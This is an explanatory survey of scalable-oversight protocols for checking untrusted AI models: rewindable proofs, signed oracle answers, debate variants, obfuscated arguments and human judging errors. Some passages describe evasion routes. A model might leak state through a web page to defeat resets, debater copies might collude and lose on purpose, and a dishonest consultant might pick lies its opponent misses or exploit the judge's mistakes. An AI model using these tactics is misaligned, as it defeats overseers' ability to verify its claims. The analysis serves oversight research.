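The last protocol in the table requires the oracle *O* to be a low-degree polynomial, but doesn't require robustness. The prover constructs a polynomial *G* whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the computation's questions, and a polynomial *F* whose values at the same points are the answers. It commits to both and proves that these questions and answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks a random point *u* in the field, has the prover reveal *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and makes a single query to check that *O*(*G*(*u*)) = *F*(*u*).

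If any answer is wrong, *F*(*z*) and *O*(*G*(*z*)) are different polynomials and agree at no more than *S* × *d* points, where *S* is the size of the computation and *d* is now the degree of the oracle. With a million steps, a degree of 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a wrong answer passes the check less than once in 10³⁰ attempts, provided the prover can't break the cryptography.

But a lawyer can't answer a query at a random point of the field. Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but one value of the extension generally depends on every entry, as in the four-document example. A party that the judge trusts may therefore have to process the whole database to answer the verifier's single query.

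### Restoring a saved state

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues used the fact that a person can return an AI model, but not a human expert, to an earlier state. Whoever runs the model can save its state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask something else, and the model will not remember the first question. If a language model keeps nothing between conversations, the judge can do this by resending the same conversation with a different last message.

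Guan and colleagues call a protocol of this kind a rewindable interactive proof. The prover's reply may depend only on the messages in the current history, and the verifier may choose any history. In the clause test with eight clauses on *x*, *y* and *z*, a single prover who hears both questions always passes. But if the verifier asks for the values in a random clause, restores the model to its earlier state and then asks about one of the variables, the second answer can't depend on the clause. The model is then in the same position as two provers in separate rooms, and the verifier catches it at least once in 24 tests on average.

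Any protocol with several separated provers works with one rewindable prover, and the chance of accepting a false claim stays the same. Any protocol with one rewindable prover can also be converted to use two separated provers, so one rewindable prover can settle exactly the problems in NEXP. But this second conversion weakens soundness, because the verifier repeats only one of the questions to the second prover. If the verifier asks *q* questions and the original chance of error is *s*, the new chance can be as high as 1 − (1 − *s*)/*q*. With 100 questions and *s* = 1/3, three runs with a rewindable prover bring the error below 5%, whereas guaranteeing this with two provers takes about 450 runs.

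Separated provers can't overcome the oracle lower bound, so a rewindable prover can't either, and Guan and colleagues also assume a robust computation. Their prover encodes its answers and a record of the whole computation, but doesn't send the encoding. Before asking about each position, the verifier rewinds the prover to the moment when it fixed the encoding, which makes checksums and hash trees unnecessary. For ε = 1%, the verifier also checks 180 oracle answers per run. Each run accepts a false claim with probability at most one third, and further runs reduce that probability.

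After reading the description of the computation once, the verifier needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, without the factor εℓ*D*. The honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues see the lack of cryptography as an advantage because AI systems are weakening confidence in its assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which were still under review at the time, and a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works if those results are correct.

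The guarantee fails if the model can store anything outside the saved state. Suppose a model with internet access posts the clause it has just seen on a web page. After the reset, it reads the page and gives a matching value for the variable. The judge believes it is questioning two isolated provers, but the second answer depends on the first question. The saved state also has to include the model's source of random numbers, and a clock could let the model vary its answers from one reset to the next. So the judge, or someone the judge trusts, has to control the machine and everything the model can write to.

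### The test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues adapted an experiment from the original 2018 debate paper. In that experiment, two agents saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and took turns revealing pixels to a judge. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few pixels. Guan and colleagues trained a network of the same design and used it as the oracle. It named the right digit for 59.4% of random sets of six pixels. Their computation ran the network on many such sets from one image, checked each time whether it named a particular digit, and returned the majority answer.

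They varied the number of sets from 2⁸ to 2²⁶, or about 67 million, for up to 50 images. At every size, the verifier made a median of between 74 and 80 oracle queries. This number hardly changed because the computations tolerated about 31% wrong answers regardless of size. At that error rate, the probability that 77 random checks all miss the wrong answers is below 2⁻⁴¹. For the largest computations, the verifier made about 840,000 times fewer queries than the computation did.

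The saving in time was smaller. With 2²⁶ sets, the verifier took about 12% as long as running the computation directly, but it was slower than direct computation with fewer than about seven million sets. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation. These comparisons are unfavourable to the protocol, because Guan and colleagues had computed the network's answers in advance and both methods only looked them up. If each answer needed a fresh run of a large model, making fewer queries would save far more time.

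The experiment measured how much work it takes to verify honest proofs. It didn't test whether a deceptive model could get past the checks, so the evidence on that comes from the theorem. The prover was an ordinary program, and nobody has shown that a language model can carry out its part reliably. The researchers selected images whose smallest computation tolerated at least 12.5% wrong answers, so the results don't show how common such robustness is. They note that with such clear majorities, the verifier could have found the answer without a prover by sampling about as many sets.

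The method is more useful when a computation processes the oracle's answers further or uses them to choose later questions, but the experiment included no such computation. A second test, without an oracle, supports the narrower claim that rewinding takes little computation. For batches of a standard hash function, the rewindable prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the prover of an existing cryptographic system based on the same underlying proof.

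### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, also from October 2026, uses digital signatures to verify computations that aren't robust. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Each time the prover consults the oracle, the oracle signs the question and answer together. The prover keeps the whole record and gives the verifier a short cryptographic argument that the record leads to the claimed result and every signature is valid. The verifier asks the oracle only for its public key. To prove a false claim, the prover would have to forge a signature on an answer the oracle never gave.

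This works even when one document decides the question. A consultant can prove that none of a million documents shows a violation if it holds the lawyer's signed verdict on each. But the lawyer first has to read all million, and could then tell the judge the result directly. Signatures reduce the judge's queries but not the lawyer's work, so they make most sense when consulting the oracle takes little work or many later claims can use the same verdicts. A database or an AI model running on trusted hardware could sign millions of answers automatically.

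The judge also has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret. A valid signature shows who gave an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The paper is mainly about confidentiality, such as how an employer could check that a worker is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records. The argument can hide the records and the questions from the employer, but the physician who signs the answers sees both.

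### Running the opponent

To show where the power of debate comes from, the same paper gives a short proof that a debate can be turned into a one-prover argument with the same guarantees if the judge can run the honest opponent's program. The proof starts with any debate in which a prover argues for a claim and an honest opponent follows a prescribed strategy. The judge runs the opponent's program and passes messages between it and the prover. If the claim is true, an honest prover wins against every opponent, including this one. If the claim is false, the prescribed opponent defeats every cheating prover.

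The judge now has to do the opponent's work as well as its own. In the search for one bad document among 2²⁰, the lower bound for a single consultant applies to the judge and opponent together, so they need about 350,000 readings on average. In the debate the judge makes one, so the opponent has to make nearly all the rest. The lower bound still holds in debate, but the search falls to the opponent, whose work the judge neither does nor checks. A trained opponent might recognize the bad document without consulting the lawyer, but then its training has already supplied the information the readings would have provided.

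The reduction requires an opponent that a polynomial-time judge can run, so it doesn't cover the original PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues, whose debaters have unlimited computing power. For debaters with realistic limits, the reduction shows that the second prover helps because it is capable and on the judge's side. If the judge had a program that it knew would play the second prover's part honestly, it could get the bad document directly from that program and wouldn't need the consultant.

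In an actual debate, the judge doesn't need to know which side is honest, which is an advantage over having to identify one trustworthy model. But someone still has to ensure that the side arguing for the truth is honest and able. Guan and colleagues object that oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any model. An opponent that colludes with the consultant names a clean document, so the lawyer finds nothing wrong and the judge accepts the false claim every time. By contrast, with 300 checks on a question that tolerates 1% wrong answers, the judge accepts a false claim less than 5% of the time, whatever the consultant does.

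Single-prover protocols work only if the judge can specify the computation, including when to consult the oracle. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to specify this way. People can still hold a debate about such a task, but the formal guarantees for debate do not apply either.

### Can training supply the honest opponent?

Supporters of debate can reply that nobody needs to find an honest model in advance, because training debaters to win against each other should produce one. In the formal sense, an opponent is honest if it plays the prescribed strategy, whatever its objective. If that strategy beats every cheating prover, an opponent whose only objective is to win will also beat them if it plays as well as possible.

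This is a good reply to the objection that debate requires a model with good intentions. The reduction shows only what training has to produce, so it is compatible with this reply. But the reply assumes that training gets close enough to the best possible play, and that ordinary rewards lead models to find flaws and explain them convincingly. A debater that is even slightly better at hiding flaws than its opponent is at finding them may win with false claims. Whether training settles on honest play at all also depends on the rules of the debate.

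The incentives also have to hold outside training. The rules make one debater's gain the other's loss, but two copies of the same model may share a goal that matters more to them than winning. If both would benefit from a false verdict, the debater arguing against it may lose on purpose. A high win rate during training wouldn't rule this out.

Even a capable opponent that always tries to win may predictably miss some kinds of flaw. Suppose it catches 95% of the false claims in training. A dishonest consultant that learns which kinds it misses can choose all its lies from the remaining 5%, and the opponent may then catch none of them. Random checks of a robust computation don't have this weakness, because they have a 95% chance of catching any given false claim. To give debate a comparable guarantee, its supporters would have to show that the opponent still catches lies when a capable adversary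 has chosen them to escape it.

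## What is left of the gap when the debaters are bounded too?

The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and even the honest one may need it. In the halving argument, Alice first writes down the state of a machine halfway through its run. A machine with only 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps before it repeats a state. At a billion steps per second, an honest Alice would need about 20 trillion years to reach the midpoint, unless she knew a shortcut. A dishonest Alice can write down any state, and an honest Bob would need just as long to find which half of the run is wrong.

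The theorem therefore shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that a real model could carry it out. Later work studies what debate can do when the honest debaters must finish in a reasonable time.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras look for honest strategies that run in polynomial time and still beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. Suppose a procedure of *T* steps answers the question, and some steps require a person's judgment. The debate then runs as follows.

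1. Alice writes out the whole run, including what the person would say wherever the procedure asks for a judgment.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong and the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that step, asking a person if the step is a judgment. Alice wins if the step is right.

If Alice's answer is right, she can write out the true run, and every step will pass. If her answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the entries before it, and Bob can find it by running the procedure himself. Each debater's work grows as *T* log *T*. The judge's work grows only as *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a question to the person. The judge asks at most one such question, however large *T* is. Extra computing power doesn't help a liar, because the whole argument is written out and each step is easy to check.

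Alice can also propose the solution herself, for example a research plan with a step-by-step justification. The debate then covers problems whose solutions people could verify with polynomially many judgments. These problems form the classes NP and MA, with human judgment as the oracle. Barnes and Christiano had found something similar in *Debate update* (2020): if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA.

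A single consultant can also reach NP and MA by sending one written message, so by this measure, limiting the debaters removes debate's advantage over a written consultancy. Debate still saves the judge a great deal of work, because with Bob the judge checks only one step of an argument that it might otherwise have to check in full.

If the procedure doesn't involve human judgment, debate saves the judge less time. For a computation with *T* steps and *S* bits of memory, the halving debate takes the judge time proportional to *S* log *T*. The best single-prover proof that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras cite takes the judge time of about *S*² times a power of log *T*, and they say it is an open question whether *S*² can be reduced to *S*. Cryptographic arguments reduce the judge's work much further if a cheating prover has limited computing power.

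Debate saves the judge the most work when the judge has to consult people, as in the search for one bad document among a million. Bob can do his part in polynomial time, but he has to predict the lawyer's verdict on every document. The judge depends on Bob even more after training, because the procedure that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose then uses no human feedback, and people trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

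### When people disagree

The debate just described assumes that every question to a person has one fixed answer. To allow for disagreement, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras treat a judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person, so each question has some probability of getting a "yes". In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step asks whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. The debaters handle each such step in this way:

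1. Alice states the probability that a person would say "yes", perhaps 75%.
2. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most 0.75, the run continues as if a person had said "yes", and otherwise as if a person had said "no".
3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
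4. If he does, the judge puts the same question to many people. Alice loses if the share who say "yes" differs from her figure by a set margin or more.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the run is the verdict. Neither debater can bias the random choice. If the copies pick 0.62 and 0.85, the sum is 1.47 and the result is the fractional part, 0.47, which counts as "yes". As long as one copy picks at random and neither sees the other's number, every result is equally likely.

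But Alice can still shift each probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and over a million steps these shifts could change the final answer. The protocol therefore requires the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than *K*δ. Any procedure of *T* steps meets this condition for some *K* of about *T*, so the condition is only useful when *K* is much smaller than *T*.

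The 2024 conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* illustrates the condition by comparing an average with a parity (whether a count is odd or even). Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The expected share of "yes" answers then changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the parity of the "yes" count is wrong 43% of the time.

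### How many people is a constant number?

When Bob objects, the judge collects *r* = 192*d*² ln 100 answers, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up to a whole number. (The paper writes "log", but the proof works with the natural logarithm.) For *K* = 1, *d* is 150, and

*r* = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

Theorists call this number constant because it doesn't depend on the length of the procedure. It is large because the judge has to measure the share of "yes" answers very precisely. The margin is 1/(4*d*), or 1/600, so Alice loses if she states 75% and the sample shows 75.2%. The number also grows with the square of *K*, and for *K* = 2 it is about 80 million.

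Many procedures would take less human effort without the debate. With *K* = 1 and these constants, the debate can save human judgments only if the procedure requires more than about 20 million of them. The debate also guarantees only a 3/5 probability of the right answer, while a single run in which people answered every question themselves would, by assumption, give the right answer with probability above 2/3. To bring the debate's error below 1%, the judge would have to take the majority verdict of about 130 debates, and each one that Bob stops needs a fresh sample.

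Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras didn't try to make the constants small. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, cuts the sample to about 3.3 million for the same chance of error. They also checked the result in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. That version, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, confirms that the protocol is correct but uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt. Still, a margin of 1/600 requires a large sample under any analysis. An ordinary poll would need about 260,000 people to come within 1/600 of a true share of 75% with 95% confidence.

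### What a count of bits leaves out

Debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For the million-gate circuit described earlier, it is at most about 23. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that letting the judge toss coins hardly reduces this number. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, a judge who tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

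The count doesn't include what the debaters write, such as Alice's million gate values. A different protocol makes the exchange much shorter for shallow circuits. The debaters start at the output gate and take turns choosing which input to follow, until they reach one bit of the question. For a balanced tree of about a million gates, 20 levels deep, they write 20 bits, and the judge reads those and one bit of the question. But to choose well, the debaters need to know the gates' values, so an honest debater may still have to evaluate most of the circuit.

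The count leaves out this computation too, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In a debate about the machine with 100 bits of memory, the judge could read a few dozen bits while the honest debater needs trillions of years to prepare. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when the debaters have limited computing power, when some checks need human judgment, and when the judge is a system whose workings nobody can inspect.

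### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can be infeasible even when the model's own computation is short. If a model needs 100,000 steps to reach an answer, and an argument people can follow takes the square of that number of steps, Alice would have to write ten billion steps.

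The debaters could instead expand only the part of the argument they disagree about, as in the halving debates. This works only if Bob knows which part is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often produce an argument that both sides know is flawed, even though neither can find the flaw. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose *N* is the product of two large primes and Alice claims that *N* is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the claim is false but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice argues that no number from 2 to *X* divides *N*, and that no number from *X* + 1 to √*N* does either. One of these statements is false. If Bob could always tell which one, he could repeat the process to find the smaller factor, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that. So he guesses, and Alice splits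 the range he picked in the same way.

If *N* has 2,048 binary digits, it takes roughly 1,024 splits to get down to a single number, and Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. The debate therefore almost certainly ends with a number that doesn't divide *N*. The judge confirms this, and Alice wins with a false claim without needing to know where the flaw was.

If the judge sides with Bob whenever he says that a long argument must have a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob can defeat a correct argument by saying the same thing. If an honest Alice gives a long proof that the test for primes works, Bob can insist that it contains an error he can't locate. Whichever debater is lying, a judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong.

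Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are much harder to find than errors in a proof. But their human debaters worked on physics problems, and for every question they had been studying, it seemed possible to construct a dishonest argument that the judge couldn't tell from an honest one. In their method, the debater starts with an answer that may be false and picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false premises from which to argue.

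Honest arguments about the physics problems were also long. Barnes and Christiano mapped one that already had about 30 steps when less than half of it was worked out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably unreasonable to expect. If a judge gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%.

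They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking it at random would expose a false conclusion. This holds if the argument is short, or if overturning it would take many flaws. The second condition is essentially the robustness that Chen and colleagues later required for their single-prover protocols.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes Bob's task from finding the false part of Alice's argument to estimating how likely each part is to be true. The protocol, first proposed in 2025, works as follows.

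1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into *q* subclaims and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob states a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random process picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and an agreed rule works out what it implies for the claim. Alice gains, on average, if Bob's new figures differ from his old one in the direction she named.
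5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. After the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's figures.

In the prime example, Bob says *N* is certainly not prime. When Alice splits the range, he says exactly one of her two statements is false and each has a 50% chance of being the false one, which is consistent with his earlier answer. To gain, Alice would have to say which 50% is too low, and she can't do that without knowing where the factor is. If she splits one of the ranges again, Bob says each quarter has a 25% chance of containing the factor. By the end, he gives the last number a chance of about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴ of dividing *N*. The judge finds that it doesn't, so Bob's estimate was off by only that amount and Alice gains almost nothing.

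Bob can also use this method dishonestly. Suppose Alice's claim is true and rests on 100 subclaims that all have to be true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 1% chance of being the false one. He has rejected a true claim, but each of his probabilities is off by only one percentage point, so Alice has little to gain by pointing this out.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be ρ-stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever someone randomly changes the true answers to the subclaims so that each is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If all 100 subclaims have to be true, ρ is 100. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the subclaims, and two thirds of them are true, ρ is 4. If Bob's figures then imply a 90% chance that a true claim is false, he must be off by at least 22.5 percentage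 points on some subclaim, and Alice can pursue that one. (The 2025 version defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem.)

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so when Bob has to tell the truth, an honest Alice gains more than she has lost so far. For an argument of *d* levels, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average. For any Alice who is right on a share *a* of the questions, some Bob can hold her average gain to at most *a*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, and he can make η smaller by doing more work.

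This Bob can need an enormous amount of computing. The theorem limits his work to a constant times *q* × 2^(3*q*) × *nd*²/η² calls to Alice's strategy. The factor 2^(3*q*) is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. Removing the incentive to lie also requires η to be well below 1/ρ^(*d*+1), so the bound grows as ρ^(2*d*) for deep arguments. The full tree of subclaims grows as *q*^*d*, so for deep arguments the bound guarantees less work than searching the whole tree only if ρ² is less than *q*. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a trained model might need less.

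The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and the right Bob depends on how Alice plays. Developers would therefore have to keep training Bob against the current Alice. Instability doesn't make the protocol unsafe, because false claims lose on average even when an argument isn't stable, but true claims with no stable argument lose as well.

### Choosing what to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument, in which Bob doesn't have to give probabilities.

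1. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers must imply the claim.
2. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities explained below, and they repeat the process on it.
4. At the bottom level, a person judges the one remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer was right.

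Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he then has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking one she is wrong about. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob would have at best a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. With a limit of 4, Alice loses for making such a fragile argument, even if it is correct.

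The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of answers critical if changing all of them would change the conclusion. Bob gives each answer a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the sensitivity, ρ. If Bob picks each answer with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one from any given critical set. In a false argument, Alice's wrong answers form such a set, because correcting them all would change the conclusion. For the 66 papers, every critical set includes at least 17 of them, so each gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' ρ-stability is the same condition.

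A debate's chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level of the argument. If every claim in a five-level argument rests on 66 out of 99 subclaims, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least (17/66)⁵, or about 1 in 882. About 2,640 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability. Each debate needs at most one human judgment, whereas the full argument has about 9.5 billion subclaims at its bottom level.

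An honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, and Bob's method works on every question regardless of how Alice plays. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable because neither debater has to adapt to the other.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box and every bottom-level question is different. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker and count every question either one asks the oracle. To reach the right verdict 95% of the time in the five-level example, the checker needs at least about 794 queries (0.9 × 882). The proof extends the argument about changing one document. With fewer queries, there is always some critical set of answers that the checker is unlikely to look at, so it probably wouldn't notice if all of those answers were different.

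Writing out the whole argument doesn't avoid this limit. The judge then asks a person only one question, but Bob has to check up to 9.5 billion predicted judgments to find that question.

### Does stability leave anything for a second prover to do?

Chen and colleagues need the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Li and colleagues point out that, for a single level of an argument, robustness implies a sensitivity of at most roughly 1/ε. A critical set has to contain more than a fraction ε of the answers, so equal weights that add up to 1/ε are enough. But low sensitivity doesn't imply robustness. If a conclusion depends on one expert's verdict and the other 98 answers don't matter, its sensitivity is 1, because Bob can always check that verdict. It still isn't robust, because changing that verdict changes the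 conclusion.

The five-level example shows how much the more flexible condition helps. If a single prover committed to all 9.5 billion bottom-level answers, with the same margins throughout, a false conclusion would need at least 17⁵ wrong answers, or about 0.015% of the list. The judge would need about 20,000 uniformly random checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. Li and colleagues' protocol needs 2,640 checks because Bob ignores the papers that Alice doesn't rely on. Alice also answers only 495 subclaims per debate, so she never has to produce the whole list.

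| Method for the five-level example | Answers the prover writes out | Human judgments | Condition on the argument | Job of the second AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with the argument written out | At least 9.5 billion | 1 | None, if judgments are fixed | Find a wrong step |
| Debate of Li and colleagues | Up to 1.3 million over all debates | About 2,640 | Low sensitivity | Choose at random |
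| One prover with a committed list | 9.5 billion | About 20,000 | Robustness | None |

But these savings don't depend on having a second AI. In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest Bob doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true. He calculates the weights from Alice's answers and the agreed rule, then makes a random choice. The judge's own computer could do both. If the rule is a majority, calculating the weights takes one division. For other rules, Bob may have to consider up to 2^*q* critical sets, which is still practical when *q* is small. If the computer replaces Bob, the protocol becomes a random interrogation of a single prover, and its guarantee no longer depends on an honest opponent. The general conversion from the previous section, in which the judge runs the honest opponent's program, therefore takes very little computation here.

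When an argument is stable, theory gives no reason to prefer two competing models to one model questioned at random. In most experiments, though, consultancy judges don't choose their questions at random and don't penalize fragile arguments. If debate beats one of these consultancies on stable arguments, better questions might have let the consultancy do as well.

Bob is still useful when an argument is fragile but short enough to write out, like the claim that none of a million documents shows a violation.

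When an argument is both fragile and too long to write out, neither approach has a guarantee. Suppose a developer tries to show that a large program has no backdoor by splitting the claim into ten parts that must all be true, then splitting each part into ten, and so on. Each level has a sensitivity of 10, so twelve levels have a total sensitivity of 10¹², which is also the number of parts at the bottom. The lower bound then requires a number of queries proportional to the size of the whole program, even if Bob is honest.

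Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims, which tend to be fragile, and debate only the claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. They ask whether another protocol could, or whether one could assume more about human judgment than black-box access.

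The lower bound also assumes that Bob knows nothing about human judgment beyond the answers to his queries, so a trained Bob could beat it for the kinds of backdoor he has learned to recognize.

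## What happens when the judge makes mistakes?

When a person such as the lawyer serves as the oracle, the theorems treat that person's answers as correct by definition. If the lawyer wrongly believes that a clause is illegal, the clause is illegal in the model. Zhang and colleagues note that this applies to the proofs for both debate and single-prover protocols. Soundness makes the verdict match what the lawyer would conclude after reading everything, even if that conclusion is wrong.

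Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, separates two questions about safety: whether the full procedure would be safe if people answered every question in it, and whether training for debate reproduces the procedure's results. A systematic human bias can make the full procedure unsafe even without debate.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. But experts may disagree about a subtask, and the paper gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is scheming. Splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how far this holds for alignment research.

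### Three kinds of error

Random errors vary from one reading to the next, for example because the lawyer is tired. If each reading of a document has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict of eleven readings is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

Systematic errors recur. A lawyer who misunderstands a clause will misjudge it in all eleven readings. Asking other lawyers helps only if most of them understand the clause.

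Errors due to persuasion depend on what an advocate says. For example, the lawyer would have judged the document correctly alone, but accepts a false claim about it after hearing a confident argument. The oracle model can't represent this failure of soundness, because an oracle's answer doesn't depend on who is arguing. An experimenter can distinguish persuasion from systematic error by asking for the lawyer's verdict both before and after the argument.

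Elasky and colleagues found that their model judges erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones. In 14 of 20 conditions, endorsements of wrong answers made up at least 70% of the judge's errors. These figures don't show how many of the wrong answers the judge would have endorsed without hearing an argument.

Theorists studied unreliable answers long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (1988), Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a weak verifier that consults an all-powerful oracle over a line on which an adversary can alter messages. If some of the oracle's messages are sure to arrive intact, the verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, even without using randomness. As in a debate with one honest side, the verifier receives true and false messages without knowing which are which. But the oracle is always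 right, so the result doesn't cover a person who sincerely gives a wrong answer.

### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

Suppose a company has a million documents, none of which shows a violation, but 10,000 of them (1%) contain an old-fashioned clause that the lawyer wrongly thinks is illegal. If the judge has the lawyer read one document at random, the verdict is wrong 1% of the time. But a consultant who knows about the lawyer's mistake can claim that the company broke the law and name one of those 10,000 documents, and the lawyer will wrongly confirm the violation every time.

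An honest opponent can't prevent this. Bob can explain that the clause is legal, but under the rules the lawyer settles the dispute, and the lawyer disagrees with him. If Alice instead makes the true claim that no document shows a violation, a dishonest Bob can name one of the same 10,000 documents and win. Both debates end in the verdict the lawyer would reach by reading all the documents, so the theorem still holds.

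An advocate who chooses how to break up a question has even more freedom. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice supports her claim with subclaims, and Bob picks one of them at random. Suppose people misjudge 10,000 of the million subclaims she could use. If she builds her case entirely from those, Bob will always pick one that people misjudge, so the error rate is 1% across all the available subclaims but 100% across the ones she uses. The agreed rule may reject some breakdowns, such as a selection of papers that leaves out most of the literature. But Li and colleagues also assume that people can easily verify that an accepted breakdown leads to the right conclusion, and people can be wrong about that too.

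### When an opponent can steer away

An opponent can get around the judge's mistakes if it is free to choose which flaw to dispute and the judge would recognize at least one. Suppose five documents show violations and Alice claims that none does. If the lawyer would miss the violation in one of them, Bob names another, and the mistake does no harm. A single consultant making Alice's claim would name none of the five. But if there is only one violation and the lawyer would miss it, Bob names the right document, and the lawyer finds nothing wrong with it and accepts Alice's false claim.

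If the lawyer had an independent 1% chance of missing each violation, the chance of missing all five would be one in ten billion. But whoever wrote the documents may have phrased all five violations in a way that this lawyer misreads.

When a question allows for some errors, the judge can make some mistakes, but they use up part of that allowance. Suppose 490,000 of the million documents are in order. To show a majority in order, a single consultant must commit to a list that misreports 10,001 documents. If the lawyer wrongly approves 10,000 defective documents, the consultant can list those as in order without being caught. It then needs only one more false entry, which 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of finding. If only 470,000 documents are in order, the consultant needs 30,001 false entries. The lawyer's mistakes hide 10,000 of these, and 300 checks find at least one of the others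 about 99.8% of the time.

The lawyer's mistakes also change what an honest debater must say. Suppose Alice and Bob use the halving method to debate how many documents are in order. Alice has to give the count the lawyer would reach by judging every document, rather than the true one. If she gives the true figures, Bob can trace the difference to a single document that the lawyer misjudges, and she loses. The strategy called honest in the theory is therefore to predict the lawyer's answers, including the wrong ones.

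### Arguments that survive some mistakes

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate that allows for human errors in unknown places. The paper assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, chooses a rule that marks up to that fraction of questions. When the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob can replace the person's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of errors of that size.

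With ε = 1%, Bob can mark the 10,000 documents that contain the old-fashioned clause, and Alice can no longer win by naming one of them. But if the company broke the law in only one document, Bob can mark that one, and Alice loses even though she is telling the truth. She can prove that a violation exists only if the lawyer would find violations in more than 10,000 documents. The protocol therefore protects against systematic error, but Alice can no longer use it to prove true claims that depend on a few answers.

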